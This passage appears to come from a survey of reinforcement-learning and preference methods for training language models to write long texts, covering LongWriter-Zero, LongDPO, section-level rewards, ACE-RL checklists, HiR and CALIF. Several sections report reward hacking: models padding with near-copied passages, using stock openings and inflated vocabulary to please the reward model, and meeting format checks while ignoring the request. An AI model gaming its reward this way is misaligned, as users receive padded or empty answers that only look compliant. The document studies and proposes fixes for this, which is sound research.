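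Training on a model's own output has also moved beyond plain SFT. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a method in which a model generates problems and answers from a list of topics. A copy of the model that is given the answer then acts as the teacher, so the student doesn't have to reproduce the answer itself. In experiments with small models on problem solving, not long-form writing, this worked better than SFT on the same data and reduced the influence of bad answers. However, the method could only strengthen knowledge the model already had, and the model's consistent errors still got into the training data. Self-Lengthen has less protection against such errors, because it trains directly on its own expanded texts and filters them only with simple rules.

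## From 2025: reinforcement learning on whole texts and on their parts

Suri, LongWriter and Self-Lengthen all train a model mainly to reproduce example answers. According to Wu and colleagues, examples written by existing models have limits, and this training also gives no direct signal about properties of the whole text, such as coherence. Each word in a story can be probable given the words before it even if the story contradicts itself on page 30.

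In reinforcement learning, the score can cover the complete text, and the model can find ways of writing that aren't in any example. But it learns nothing about qualities the score doesn't measure.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues used this approach to train LongWriter-Zero from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. They took English requests from WildChat and Chinese ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar public log, and kept those that called for long answers.

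### Comparing answers to the same request

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same request. The model writes a group of answers, each answer gets a reward r, and the program computes an advantage for each one:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that request.

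GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Let the ratio be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each answer, training tries to increase

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage )

where clip keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good answer has become 20% more probable, there is nothing to gain from raising it further in that update. GRPO usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but Wu and colleagues removed it, following advice from earlier work on reasoning.

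### Rewards for length, writing and format

For the length reward, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, first reads each request and estimates a suitable range of word counts. If the request names a length, the range is within 10% of it, so a 3,000-word essay should have 2,700 to 3,300 words. Otherwise the model has to work out what the user wants. For example, "How do I start writing my thesis from scratch" is a request for advice, which calls for 400 to 800 words.

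An answer within the range earns 1. Outside it, the reward falls in a straight line:

length reward = words written / lower limit, if the answer is too short

length reward = (maximum − words written) / (maximum − upper limit), if it is too long

For the 3,000-word essay, an answer of 1,350 words scores 1,350/2,700 = 0.5. The penalty for writing too much depends on the maximum, which the paper doesn't give. If it were 12,000 words, the highest limit QwQ-32B may predict, the penalty for writing twice the requested length would be fairly mild, as an answer of 6,000 words would still score 0.69.

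The writing reward comes from a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its training minimised

loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

The loss is 0.31 if the better answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The resulting scores are meant to reflect fluency, coherence and helpfulness.

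The format reward checks that the output has one thinking section followed by one answer section, and penalises repetition. Without that penalty, a model could reach the right length by repeating nearly the same paragraph.

Wu and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each reward and then average the three. Averaging the raw rewards would give more influence to whichever varied most. If length rewards in a group varied by 0.5 and writing scores by 0.1, length would count five times as much. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation removes that imbalance. But when every answer in a group is almost exactly the right length, it also makes tiny differences in length count as much as large differences in writing quality.

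### Thinking first made the largest difference

To track progress during training, Wu and colleagues built Arena-Write, a set of 100 real writing requests, 40 of which need more than 2,000 words. Qwen2.5-72B compares each answer with answers from six other models, and the results are converted into an Elo rating. On the standard Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%.

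The table gives results for versions of the model with and without two additions. The first is the thinking section, in which the model plans and reviews before it answers. The second is further pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly Chinese and English books, before reinforcement learning begins. The last two rows show SFT models trained on LongWriter-6k and shared chatbot conversations from the ShareGPT collection.

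| Training | Arena-Write (Elo) | WritingBench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no thinking | 668 | 8.04 |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking | 1,221 | 8.12 |
| The same, after further pretraining (LongWriter-Zero) | 1,447 | 8.69 |
| SFT | 964 | 8.08 |
| SFT after further pretraining | 971 | not reported |

Thinking added 553 points on Arena-Write but only 0.08 on WritingBench, so its benefit depends heavily on the test. Further pretraining raised scores on both.

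Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning clearly beats SFT, but their results show this only for reinforcement learning combined with thinking. The reinforcement learning models in that comparison used thinking, while the SFT examples contained none. Without thinking, reinforcement learning scored almost 300 points below SFT on Arena-Write and about the same on WritingBench. An SFT model trained on examples with good thinking sections would have been a fairer comparison.

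The same problem affects their finding that further pretraining raised the reinforcement learning model by 226 points and the SFT model by only 7. They attribute this to the quality of the SFT examples, which is plausible. However, 1% of the pretraining data, or about 300 million tokens, consisted of thinking samples from the earlier reinforcement learning model. Those samples would help the reinforcement learning model, which has to think, but would do little for the SFT model, which doesn't. The samples are also synthetic text, which LongWriter-Zero's abstract says the method doesn't need.

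A second comparison avoids the difference in thinking. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to write short stories, using 1,388 human stories with a synthetic thinking section added to each. GRPO raised the model's score on their story rubric from 18.5 to 49.7, while SFT on the same data lowered it to −60.6. The rubric favours GRPO because it also supplied the GRPO reward, but the order was the same on WritingBench (7.8 for GRPO, 6.8 before training, 2.7 for SFT). SFT doesn't normally lower scores this much, so the collapse may be due more to this one run, on a small dataset, than to SFT in general.

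Rajendhran and colleagues also addressed a weakness of GRPO: the model learns little when the answers in a group are similar. They added the human story to each group of five model answers and scored it in the same way. The human story usually scored higher, so it gave the model a better example to move towards. This raised the overall rubric score only slightly, from 49.7 to 52.1, but raised the score on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words from 37.7 to 44.1. Those lengths were at least twice that of any story in the training data.

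### Why the thinking stopped growing

In mathematics, reinforcement learning often steadily lengthens models' thinking sections, but LongWriter-Zero's grew at first and then levelled off. Wu and colleagues suggest that once a plan is good enough, more thinking mostly means drafting whole paragraphs in advance, which adds little and uses up space in the context window.

The training cap probably contributed to the plateau. Thinking and text together could not exceed 14,000 tokens, so in a long answer more thinking left less room for the text, and a shortened text would lose some of its length reward. Training again with a higher cap would show whether the plateau comes from the cap or from the writing task itself.

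The cap also limits what we can learn from the experiment about very long texts. By Google's ratio, 14,000 tokens is 8,400 to 11,200 English words, including the thinking, so LongWriter-Zero never generated a 20,000-word text during this training.

### Related judges, repeated lines and missing facts

The Arena-Write results warrant some caution because the judge and the writing reward model both derive from Qwen2.5-72B. They may share biases, and LongWriter-Zero had ample opportunity to learn them over 150 steps of training. WritingBench isn't fully independent either, since its critic model is built on Qwen2.5-7B.

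Other judges also preferred LongWriter-Zero, so the improvement is real, even if Arena-Write exaggerates it. On about 200 requests, GPT-4.1 gave it win rates of 62% to 98% against six strong models. Three human annotators preferred it to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, though they called more ties. Its overall score on LongBench-Write was 86.3, higher than LongWriter-9B after DPO (84.0) but lower than GPT-4o with AgentWrite (89.1), which Wu and colleagues left out of their table.

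LongWriter-Zero's lead over larger models didn't last. In a WritingBench comparison in *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026), it scored 80.3 out of 100, behind a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 (83.2) and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B (81.5). Its weakest area was literature and art, where it scored 76.1 against 85.7 for DeepSeek-R1.

Rajendhran and colleagues report the most damaging results. They asked LongWriter-Zero for stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words, and in a typical output, 58% of the non-empty lines were exact copies of earlier lines in the same story. The model also wrote around 10,000 words almost regardless of the length requested. When asked for 2,000 to 3,000 words, it wrote a median of 10,990.

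LongWriter-Zero can't usually write answers four times too long, because such an answer gets a length score of 0 on LongBench-Write, where Wu and colleagues report an average of 84.2. Rajendhran and colleagues warn that their story prompts differ from the ones LongWriter-Zero trained on. But they found far less repetition on WritingBench and LongBench-Write, where its answers averaged only 2,500 to 3,400 words. Good scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well it writes texts of 10,000 words, which the method was meant to produce.

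Wu and colleagues had seen signs of this themselves. In an appendix on limitations, they describe three forms of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better:

- It opened texts with stock phrases such as "Early morning", which reliably scored well.
- It inserted slightly altered copies of earlier passages to reach the required length.
- It added sophisticated-sounding terms where they weren't needed, because the writing reward model favoured them.

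Adding stronger checks for structure and repetition reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them. Near-copies are the hardest to fix, because every extra word raises the length reward until the text reaches the target, and the repetition check misses some near-copies.

None of the three rewards checks facts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the writing reward model doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy, so a report with invented figures could score as high as a correct one.

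Contradictions can get through too, even in short texts. One of the paper's showcase answers is a 400-word ghost story for a user who asked for "clear logic". The narrator remembers being rocked to sleep as a child while the mother hummed lullabies, but a few sentences later we learn that the mother died giving birth to the narrator. The model's thinking section, which is longer than the story, includes a reminder to check for logical inconsistencies.

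### One score for thousands of tokens

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. Suppose a report has five sections that deserve 4, 4, 1, 4 and 4 points, for a total of 17, and the average report in its group gets 15. The report is above average, so training makes the whole report more probable, including the bad third section. Working out which part of an answer earned its reward is called the credit assignment problem.

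Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, show how the problem grows with length. If the reward for a text is the sum of the rewards its sections deserve, the signal for section t is

rₜ + (sum of the rewards for all other sections)

and the second part is mostly noise as far as section t is concerned. If the sections' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, section t accounts for only 1/T of the variation in the total, where T is the number of sections. That is 20% for a text of five sections and 5% for one of twenty. With enough samples the noise averages out, but long texts are expensive to sample.

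The obvious remedy is to score the parts separately, but a good score for one part has to take some account of the rest, because the parts of a text depend on each other. A detective story may need a dull-looking clue in chapter 2 to make chapter 20 work, and a score based on chapter 2 alone would be lower because of it.

Researchers have chosen different parts to score. *R2-Write* (2026) scores the points in the thinking section where the model notices a problem and proposes a solution, but adds that reward only if the answer itself earned a positive one, so that a model isn't rewarded for impressive reflection followed by a bad text. Others score a checklist of constraints instead of passages. The three methods below score passages, edits to an outline, and sections.

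### LongDPO: preference pairs for each passage

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, February 2025) applied the idea to preference tuning. It compares two possible next passages that follow the same beginning, rather than two complete answers, so any difference in quality must come from the passages themselves.

They started from two models already trained on LongWriter's data, one based on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen2.5-7B. To collect the pairs, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. It works as follows:

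1. The model writes four candidates for the next passage, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
2. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct grades each candidate from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including accuracy, logical consistency, lack of repetition and reading experience. The average is the candidate's reward.
3. The program checks the candidates, best first, against a memory of facts from the passages already selected. It skips any that contradict those facts.
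4. The best remaining candidate becomes the preferred passage, and a random one of the others becomes the rejected passage.
5. If the preferred passage averages 2.5 or less, the 70-billion-parameter model writes a critique of it, and the smaller model writes a new version using up to three of the suggestions.

The search goes at most four passages deep and yields one pair at each level. Training then minimises

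loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(w)/P₀(w)) − log(P(l)/P₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred passage and l is the rejected one. P is the probability the model assigns to a passage, given the request and all earlier passages. P₀ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy.

The table shows scores on English LongBench-Write requests for 4,000 words or more. The last row shows average scores across three settings of the threshold in step 5.

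| Training | Llama: length | Llama: quality | Qwen: length | Qwen: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.8 | 79.2 | 58.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 81.1 | 80.9 | 60.9 | 78.8 |
| Passage pairs without critiques | 83.9 | 79.5 | 64.0 | 80.2 |
| Passage pairs with critiques | 87.8 | 81.9 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

In LongDPO, comparing passages instead of whole answers raised the length scores by about 3 points and had no consistent effect on quality. Adding critiques from a much larger model raised length scores by about 4 more points and quality scores by 2 to 3. When the small models wrote their own critiques, the gains mostly disappeared, so much of the improvement came from the larger model's help rather than from better credit assignment.

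Ping and colleagues report a larger quality gain for the Llama model in their main results, to 85.1 with a threshold of 2.5. Quality was 80.2 with a threshold of 2.0 and 80.6 with 3.0, no better than with ordinary DPO. The scores are bound to be noisy, because the published grades are consistent with averages over just 12 requests.

They also used LongGenBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions at set points in a very long text. In one example, a character's weekly diary has to mention a visit to the farmers' market in week 10 and every five weeks after that. The starting model included the visit in week 10 but left it out in week 15, while the LongDPO version included both. In 32,000-token texts, the Llama model completed 34.5% of the required parts before this training, 65.2% after ordinary DPO and 67.0% after LongDPO, so ordinary DPO achieved nearly all of the gain.

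People preferred LongDPO's texts to those of the starting models by 61.7% to 21.6% on consistency, and by similar margins on diversity and informativeness. They did not compare LongDPO's texts with texts from ordinary DPO.

### OutlineForge: learning to edit an outline

*OutlineForge* (Bao, He and Yang, 2026) makes decisions about a text's outline instead of the text itself. It starts with an empty outline of a scientific paper and improves it through a series of edits. Ordinary code can make some edits, such as moving or deleting a section, while others, such as expanding a point, require a language model. Each decision is a single edit, so the model doesn't have to generate thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback.

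To create training data, the researchers collected 1,500 finished papers and had a program delete or damage parts of them. They then trained models to reverse the damage. Most papers took 200 to 300 steps to reduce to an empty outline, so the system gets the same number of steps to build a paper.

Bao and colleagues say their rewards cover scientific correctness, coherence and faithful citation, but they give no formulas or weights. They tested the system on writing literature surveys, and their scores appear to measure how well the cited references match the right ones. Precision is the share of the system's choices that are correct, recall is the share of the correct items that it finds, and F1 combines the two.

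| System, 200 steps | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutlineForge with a fine-tuned Phi model (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.678 | 0.317 | 0.422 |
| OutlineForge with GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 0.612 | 0.264 | 0.352 |
| SurveyForge, an earlier system, with GPT-4o-mini | 0.346 | 0.261 | 0.285 |

A small fine-tuned model beat a stronger general one, which is encouraging. But GPT-4o-mini, with no special training, also did better with OutlineForge than with SurveyForge, so the editing procedure must account for some of the improvement. The experiments can't show whether the rewards helped, because they don't include the Phi model without special training, or with fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The test also measures references more than prose. The researchers note that a poor early decision about structure can carry through all the later edits.

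### Short-horizon supervision: a reward for each section

The November 2026 study by Xu and colleagues tests credit assignment much more directly, because it trains models on whole-text and section rewards with the same algorithm. Each training request contains a research question, an outline, the title of the next section and the text of all earlier ones. The model writes eight versions of that section. Gemini-2.5-Flash gives each version three scores from 0 to 5, for sticking to its title, following logically from the earlier text and helping to answer the research question. The average of these scores is the reward, which GRPO uses to compare the eight versions.

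All eight follow the same earlier text, so nothing in the rest of the report affects the comparison. The second grade rewards consistency with that earlier text. No grade measures a section's effect on later ones, so the model isn't penalized for using up material that a later section needs. The earlier sections come from reference texts, so in training the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, though it must when it writes a whole report.

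Xu and colleagues made 6,163 training examples from 1,378 synthetic reports and tested the models on DeepResearch Bench, where models write research reports based on supplied documents.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.5 | 35.9 | 26.1 |
| Best of eight answers, no further training | 34.8 | 35.9 | 26.9 |
| One reward for the whole report | 33.4 | 36.0 | 27.6 |
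| One overall grade for each section | 34.6 | 36.5 | 29.6 |
| Three grades for each section | 35.6 | 38.8 | 31.2 |

Section rewards did best with all three models. The third and fourth rows both use a single overall grade, so comparing them shows most clearly the effect of scoring sections separately, which is a gain of 0.5 to 2 points. More detailed grading adds another 1 to 2.4 points.

Another experiment supports their explanation. They graded the sections of Qwen3-8B's reports separately, but added up the grades and applied the total to the whole report. Qwen3-8B scored 34.2 this way, against 35.6 when each section received its own reward. The grading was equally detailed in both cases, so the difference probably comes from credit assignment. On WritingBench, though, grading by section accounted for 5.1 points of the improvement, and keeping the rewards separate for only 1.8.

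In tests with two to ten sections, Qwen3-8B did best with six. With fewer, each reward covers too much text, and with more, the report starts to lose overall coherence.

Training on whole-report rewards was also unstable. Without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, it collapsed after about 80 steps, and with the penalty it soon stopped improving. Training on sections took longer per step (52.8 seconds against 45.2) but reached the target score in 300 steps, which took 4.4 hours, while training on whole reports was still unstable after 450 steps.

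As with LongWriter-Zero, the evaluation isn't independent of the training, because Gemini-2.5-Flash both supplied the rewards and graded the final reports. A smaller check with a Qwen model as the judge ranked the methods in the same order.

The human ratings are a better test, but the paper misreports them. Three annotators ranked reports from the untrained model and the two trained ones for each of 100 questions. The published average ranks are 1.84 for section rewards, 2.41 for whole-report rewards and 2.72 for the untrained model. These add up to 6.97, but average ranks for three reports must add up to 6. The win rates in the appendix imply averages of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16, which add up to 6. By those figures, the annotators preferred section rewards to whole-report rewards in 56% of comparisons. That advantage is much smaller than the published ranks suggest, and barely larger than chance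 could plausibly produce.

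## From 2025: constraints as rewards

The whole-text rewards described so far mostly measure general qualities such as fluency and coherence, but users often have more specific requirements. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-RL*, give the example of a 3,000-word story about a struggling young couple that must end in the style of O. Henry. A fluent, coherent story could earn a high score even if it lacked the ironic twist that such an ending requires.

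Since 2025, several groups have trained models by checking each answer against the constraints in its instruction and using the results as the reward. Suri had also trained on constraints, but it used finished human texts rather than answers written by the model being trained.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is one that ordinary code can check, such as a word count, a number of headings or a required phrase. A soft constraint concerns meaning or style, such as a melancholy tone, so a model or a person has to judge it. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a training set with about 123,000 constraints, 62% of them hard.

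Many methods use both kinds of check. *VerIF* (2025) found code more accurate for hard constraints and a model judge more accurate for soft ones. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference also matters in training. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on a judge's grades alone met every constraint in 65.7% of the requests in IFEval, a test of 25 kinds of hard constraint. With code checks added to the reward, the figure was 69.2%. But code can check only surface features of a text, such as whether a report has a section headed "Risks", and not whether the risks described there are real.

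Hard constraints are easy to check and to add to almost any request. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added several at a time to ordinary requests and rewarded the model for each one it met. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, their own test of 58 more difficult kinds of constraint that the training didn't include. Training with up to five or six constraints per request worked better than training with up to three, even though no test request had more than three. By September 2026, at least one general training recipe, *Rufus-Air* (2026), included such training as a regular stage, with two to six constraints per request.

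### ACE-RL: a checklist for every request

ACE-RL applies the idea to longer texts, where most of the important constraints are soft and many are unstated. It works as follows:

1. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model, picks out requests from WildChat that are likely to need more than 2,000 words.
2. The same model turns each request into a checklist, typically of two to eight questions. Some cover what the user asked for, and others cover what a good answer would include anyway.
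3. It then estimates a suitable length from the request and the checklist, or uses the length the user gave.
4. During training, the model writes 32 answers to each request. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, acts as the verifier and rates each answer on every question as fully met (1 point), partially met (0.5) or not met (0).

The resulting set has 32,000 requests, with an average of 5.5 questions and a target length of 2,269 words (characters in Chinese). The constraint reward is the average rating, and the length reward depends on the relative error d, which is the difference between the actual and target lengths divided by the target:

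length reward = 1 if d is 0.2 or less, otherwise exp(−0.5 × (d − 0.2))

total reward = (constraint reward + length reward) / 2

GRPO then compares the total rewards of the answers to each request.

Suppose an answer has 1,000 words when the target is 2,000, and it fully meets three of five constraints, partially meets a fourth and misses the fifth. Its constraint reward is 3.5/5 = 0.70. Its relative length error is 0.5, which gives a length reward of exp(−0.15) ≈ 0.86. The total reward is the average of the two, 0.78. Doubling the answer's length would add only 0.07, while meeting the missed constraint would add 0.10. Even a 200-word answer would get a length reward of 0.70. ACE-RL therefore encourages correct length much less than its equal weighting of the two rewards suggests.

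The checklists also have gaps. In one published example, a user requests a storage server design and lists 18 disks but has only 17 drive bays. None of the eight checklist questions covers whether the disks fit in the bays, so a design that needs all 18 disks could get full marks. Two of the questions also overlap, as both cover keeping the slow disks apart from the main storage. In another example, a user wants to explore a fictional society and writes "Do not write a story yet", but no question on that checklist covers this instruction.

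### ACE-RL against SFT and general writing rewards

Chen and colleagues compared ACE-RL with two other training methods, SFT on LongWriter's data and reinforcement learning in which Qwen3-8B graded general writing quality. The table gives WritingBench scores out of 100.

| Model | No further training | LongWriter SFT | General writing reward | ACE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.6 | 51.3 | 61.3 | 75.7 |
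| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1 | 56.3 | 70.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.1 | 70.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 69.3 | not tested | 76.1 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.4 | not tested | 79.7 | 82.6 |

ACE-RL scored highest in every row, averaging 20.7 points above SFT and 7.3 above the general reward. The lead over the general reward was smallest for the two thinking models, at 3 to 4 points. On Arena-Write, the 7-billion-parameter model won 58% of its comparisons after ACE-RL, 44% after training on the general reward and 42% after SFT. Human raters also preferred the Qwen3-4B model trained with ACE-RL to the one trained with the general reward.

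The automatic tests probably favour ACE-RL somewhat. WritingBench grades each answer against criteria written for that request, which is close to what ACE-RL trains for. The Arena-Write judge is the same model that wrote the checklists.

The researchers attribute the gain to clearer differences between answers. The general grades for a group of answers fell within a narrow range, while the checklist scores were more spread out. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a narrow range is a problem only when the small differences that remain are mostly noise. Specific questions also seem to be easier for a weak verifier to judge. With Qwen3-4B as the checklist verifier, the smallest model in the table reached 71.3, 10 points more than with general grades from Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size.

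Weng and colleagues got a similar result in a separate experiment. Rewarding their 7-billion-parameter model with a judge's general grades raised its WritingBench score from 50.4 to 53.2, while a weighted checklist raised it to 57.9. But a general reward model trained on preference comparisons did slightly better than the checklist, at 58.7, so a general reward can work well for writing if the reward model has learned to grade. The checklist had a clearer advantage on IFEval, where it raised the score by 7.6 points and the general reward model lowered it by 1.

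The way a checklist is made affects how much it helps. In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes 15 to 20 criteria for a request, merges the overlapping ones to leave five to eight, and describes what each score would look like. The writing model receives these criteria before it starts, and they later determine its reward. Qwen3-4B scored 86.3 on WritingBench after training this way, compared with 76.6 when a model wrote the criteria in a single step. After the SFT stage alone, single-step criteria were no better than none (71.9 against 72.5).

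Four experts rated the 8-billion-parameter version at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.59 before training and above LongWriter-Zero's 0.68. Part of that gain may come from the criteria in its prompt, which the other models didn't get.

### Rewarding the share met or only complete success

With several constraints, a reward can be the share that an answer meets, or it can be 1 for meeting all of them and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user asks for a story with five constraints, and the model writes four answers:

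| Answer | 2,000 words | Four chapters | "Lighthouse" in first line | First person | Surprise ending | Share met | All met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | yes | no | yes | no | no | 0.4 | 0 |

If an answer is rewarded only for meeting every constraint, all four rewards are 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from this request. This happens more often as constraints are added. If a model meets each constraint 70% of the time, independently of the others, its answers meet every constraint 17% of the time when there are five and 3% of the time when there are ten. In a group of eight answers, the chance that none succeeds is 23% with five constraints and 80% with ten.

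Rewarding the share gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the model moves towards answer A. That is useful, but B, the only answer with a surprise ending, gets an advantage of 0. The model could keep improving on the four easier constraints without ever learning the fifth. Zhang and colleagues call this reward ambiguity, because two answers can earn the same reward while failing in different ways.

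The choice of reward made little difference in their experiments. They trained three models with each reward and tested them on seven benchmarks, counting only answers that met every constraint. Rewarding the share of constraints met gave better results in 17 of the 21 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 21 was 0.7 points.

### Reusing failed answers

Zhang and colleagues then developed Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), a method meant to learn more from failed answers. When an answer misses some constraints, HiR deletes them from the instruction. Answer A fails the original request, but it fully satisfies the same request without the surprise ending. HiR trains on both versions, with a reward of 0 for the original pair and 1 for the rewritten one. Like I-ORPO, it contrasts one text under two instructions, but the model wrote the text itself.

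The model writes six answers to each request, and HiR reuses two of the failed ones. Early in training, HiR favours answers the model was uncertain about while writing, to add variety. Later, it increasingly favours answers that met the most constraints.

HiR beat the share reward in all 21 comparisons, by 3.2 points on average. Reusing randomly chosen failures still gained 1.9 points, so most of the improvement came from reusing failures rather than from how HiR chose them. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged soft constraints in both training and testing, but HiR also did better on IFEval and IFBench, where code checks the responses.

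### Stabilising training with MDP-GRPO

Rewards based on a handful of constraints can take only a few values, which causes trouble for GRPO. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, identify three problems:

- When every answer in a group meets the same number of constraints, all the advantages are zero.
- When the rewards are nearly the same, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the difference. If seven of eight answers meet four constraints out of five and the other meets three, that one gets an advantage of −2.65. It would get exactly the same if it had met none.
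- GRPO ignores the absolute level. A group whose answers meet four or five constraints can get the same advantages as one whose answers meet none or one.

Their method, MDP-GRPO, makes three main changes. It samples each answer in a group with a different amount of randomness, so that the rewards vary more. It adds a second advantage that compares the answer with a fixed standard instead of with the group:

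fixed-standard advantage = 2 × √C × (share met − 0.5)

where C is the number of constraints. Finally, it caps both advantages, with a higher cap for negative ones so that failures count more, and combines them with weights of 0.8 for the group comparison and 0.2 for the fixed standard. A group in which every answer meets all five constraints now produces a positive signal. But so does one in which every answer meets only three, because the standard is set at half.

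The table shows the percentage of requests for which Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B met every constraint, with groups of eight answers.

| Training | Gemma: IFEval | Gemma: own test | Llama: IFEval | Llama: own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.1 | 18.8 | 46.8 | 20.8 |
| GRPO | 62.4 | 29.0 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| MDP-GRPO | 64.1 | 32.8 | 59.8 | 25.2 |

Ordinary GRPO produced most of the improvement, and MDP-GRPO's changes added 0.4 to 3.8 points. Versions with only some of the changes often did as well as the full method or better. On the researchers' own test, which has more constraints per request, Gemma trained with MDP-GRPO met 70% of the individual constraints, but only a third of its answers met every constraint in the request.

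### Meeting the constraints without answering

None of these code checks measures the quality of the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that their trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task, and their main model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

In October 2026, Yoon, Seo and colleagues measured the problem directly in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They scored constraint satisfaction with code and had strong models rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the underlying request. Frontier models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for an explanation it wrote without constraints. When the request also required exactly five numbers, it wrote little more than the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but scored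 2.00.

Training on the checks makes this worse. One user asked what preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads are, and wanted the answer as a list with an unusual bullet marker. After training, a model listed only the four words, with the right marker. Another model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, answered only "config".

Yoon and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. The table gives the average results on IFBench, including those for their correction, CALIF.

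| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF uses the original model's own probabilities to detect answers that ignore the request. It removes the constraints from the instruction and computes how probable the answer is, averaged over its tokens. "Config" is an improbable answer to a request to explain some code, so it scores low. Before training, the original model also writes one answer with the constraints and one without, and their scores become the lower and upper limits. The reward is then:

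- the share of constraints met, if the new answer scores below the lower limit;
- that share plus 0.1, if it scores between the limits and meets at least one constraint;
- 0, if it scores above the upper limit.

The upper limit is there because repetitive text is very probable. When the researchers rewarded probability directly, Qwen3-1.7B's answers became repetitive and grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

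CALIF kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, but some of the lost gain came from nearly empty answers. Among answers that passed only after training, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 with the constraint reward alone. On tests that include soft constraints, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the constraint reward alone did so in 14. Giving the bonus for a good grade from a larger model judge instead led to higher quality than CALIF but fewer satisfied constraints in the two configurations tested.

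Constraints like these inevitably reduce quality to some extent. For example, nobody can write a good recipe without using any word twice, another constraint that Pyatkin and colleagues discuss. But the constraints in a request for a long story or report are usually compatible with writing it well.

### What may not carry over to long texts

Most of these studies used short answers, and none trained on texts of 10,000 words.

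| Study | Constraints per request | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (ACE-RL) | 5.5 on average, hard and soft | Average target 2,269 words; cap of 8,192 tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues (Writer-R1) | 5 to 8 criteria | Average of 1,835 words in one test |
| Zhang and colleagues (HiR) | At least 5, hard and soft | Cap of 4,096 tokens |
| Pyatkin and colleagues | Up to 6, hard | Cap of 2,048 tokens, or 10,240 with reasoning |
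| Yoon and colleagues (CALIF) | 1 to 5, hard | Cap of 2,048 tokens, or 8,192 with thinking |
| Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues (MDP-GRPO) | 1 to 6, hard | Cap of 1,024 tokens |

Code can check a word count as reliably in a novel as in a paragraph, but soft constraints get harder to judge as texts get longer, and GPT-4o was already unreliable at judging them in Suri's evaluation. If the model includes a required clue in chapter 12 and the verifier misses it, training will penalize the model for following the instruction.

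HiR could also reward texts that are too short. If a user asks for 10,000 words and the model writes 2,000, HiR would delete the length requirement and treat the text as a success. This would train the model to write 2,000 words when no length is given, but give it little practice in writing 10,000.

Reward hacking would probably take a different form too. A one-word answer can't meet a minimum of 5,000 words, so a model is more likely to pad its text, as LongWriter-Zero did. It could also invent details. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found that rewarding long-form answers for covering a list of points, without also rewarding factual support, made them less factually grounded. ACE-RL has no separate reward for accuracy or penalty for repetition, so the checklist has to cover both.

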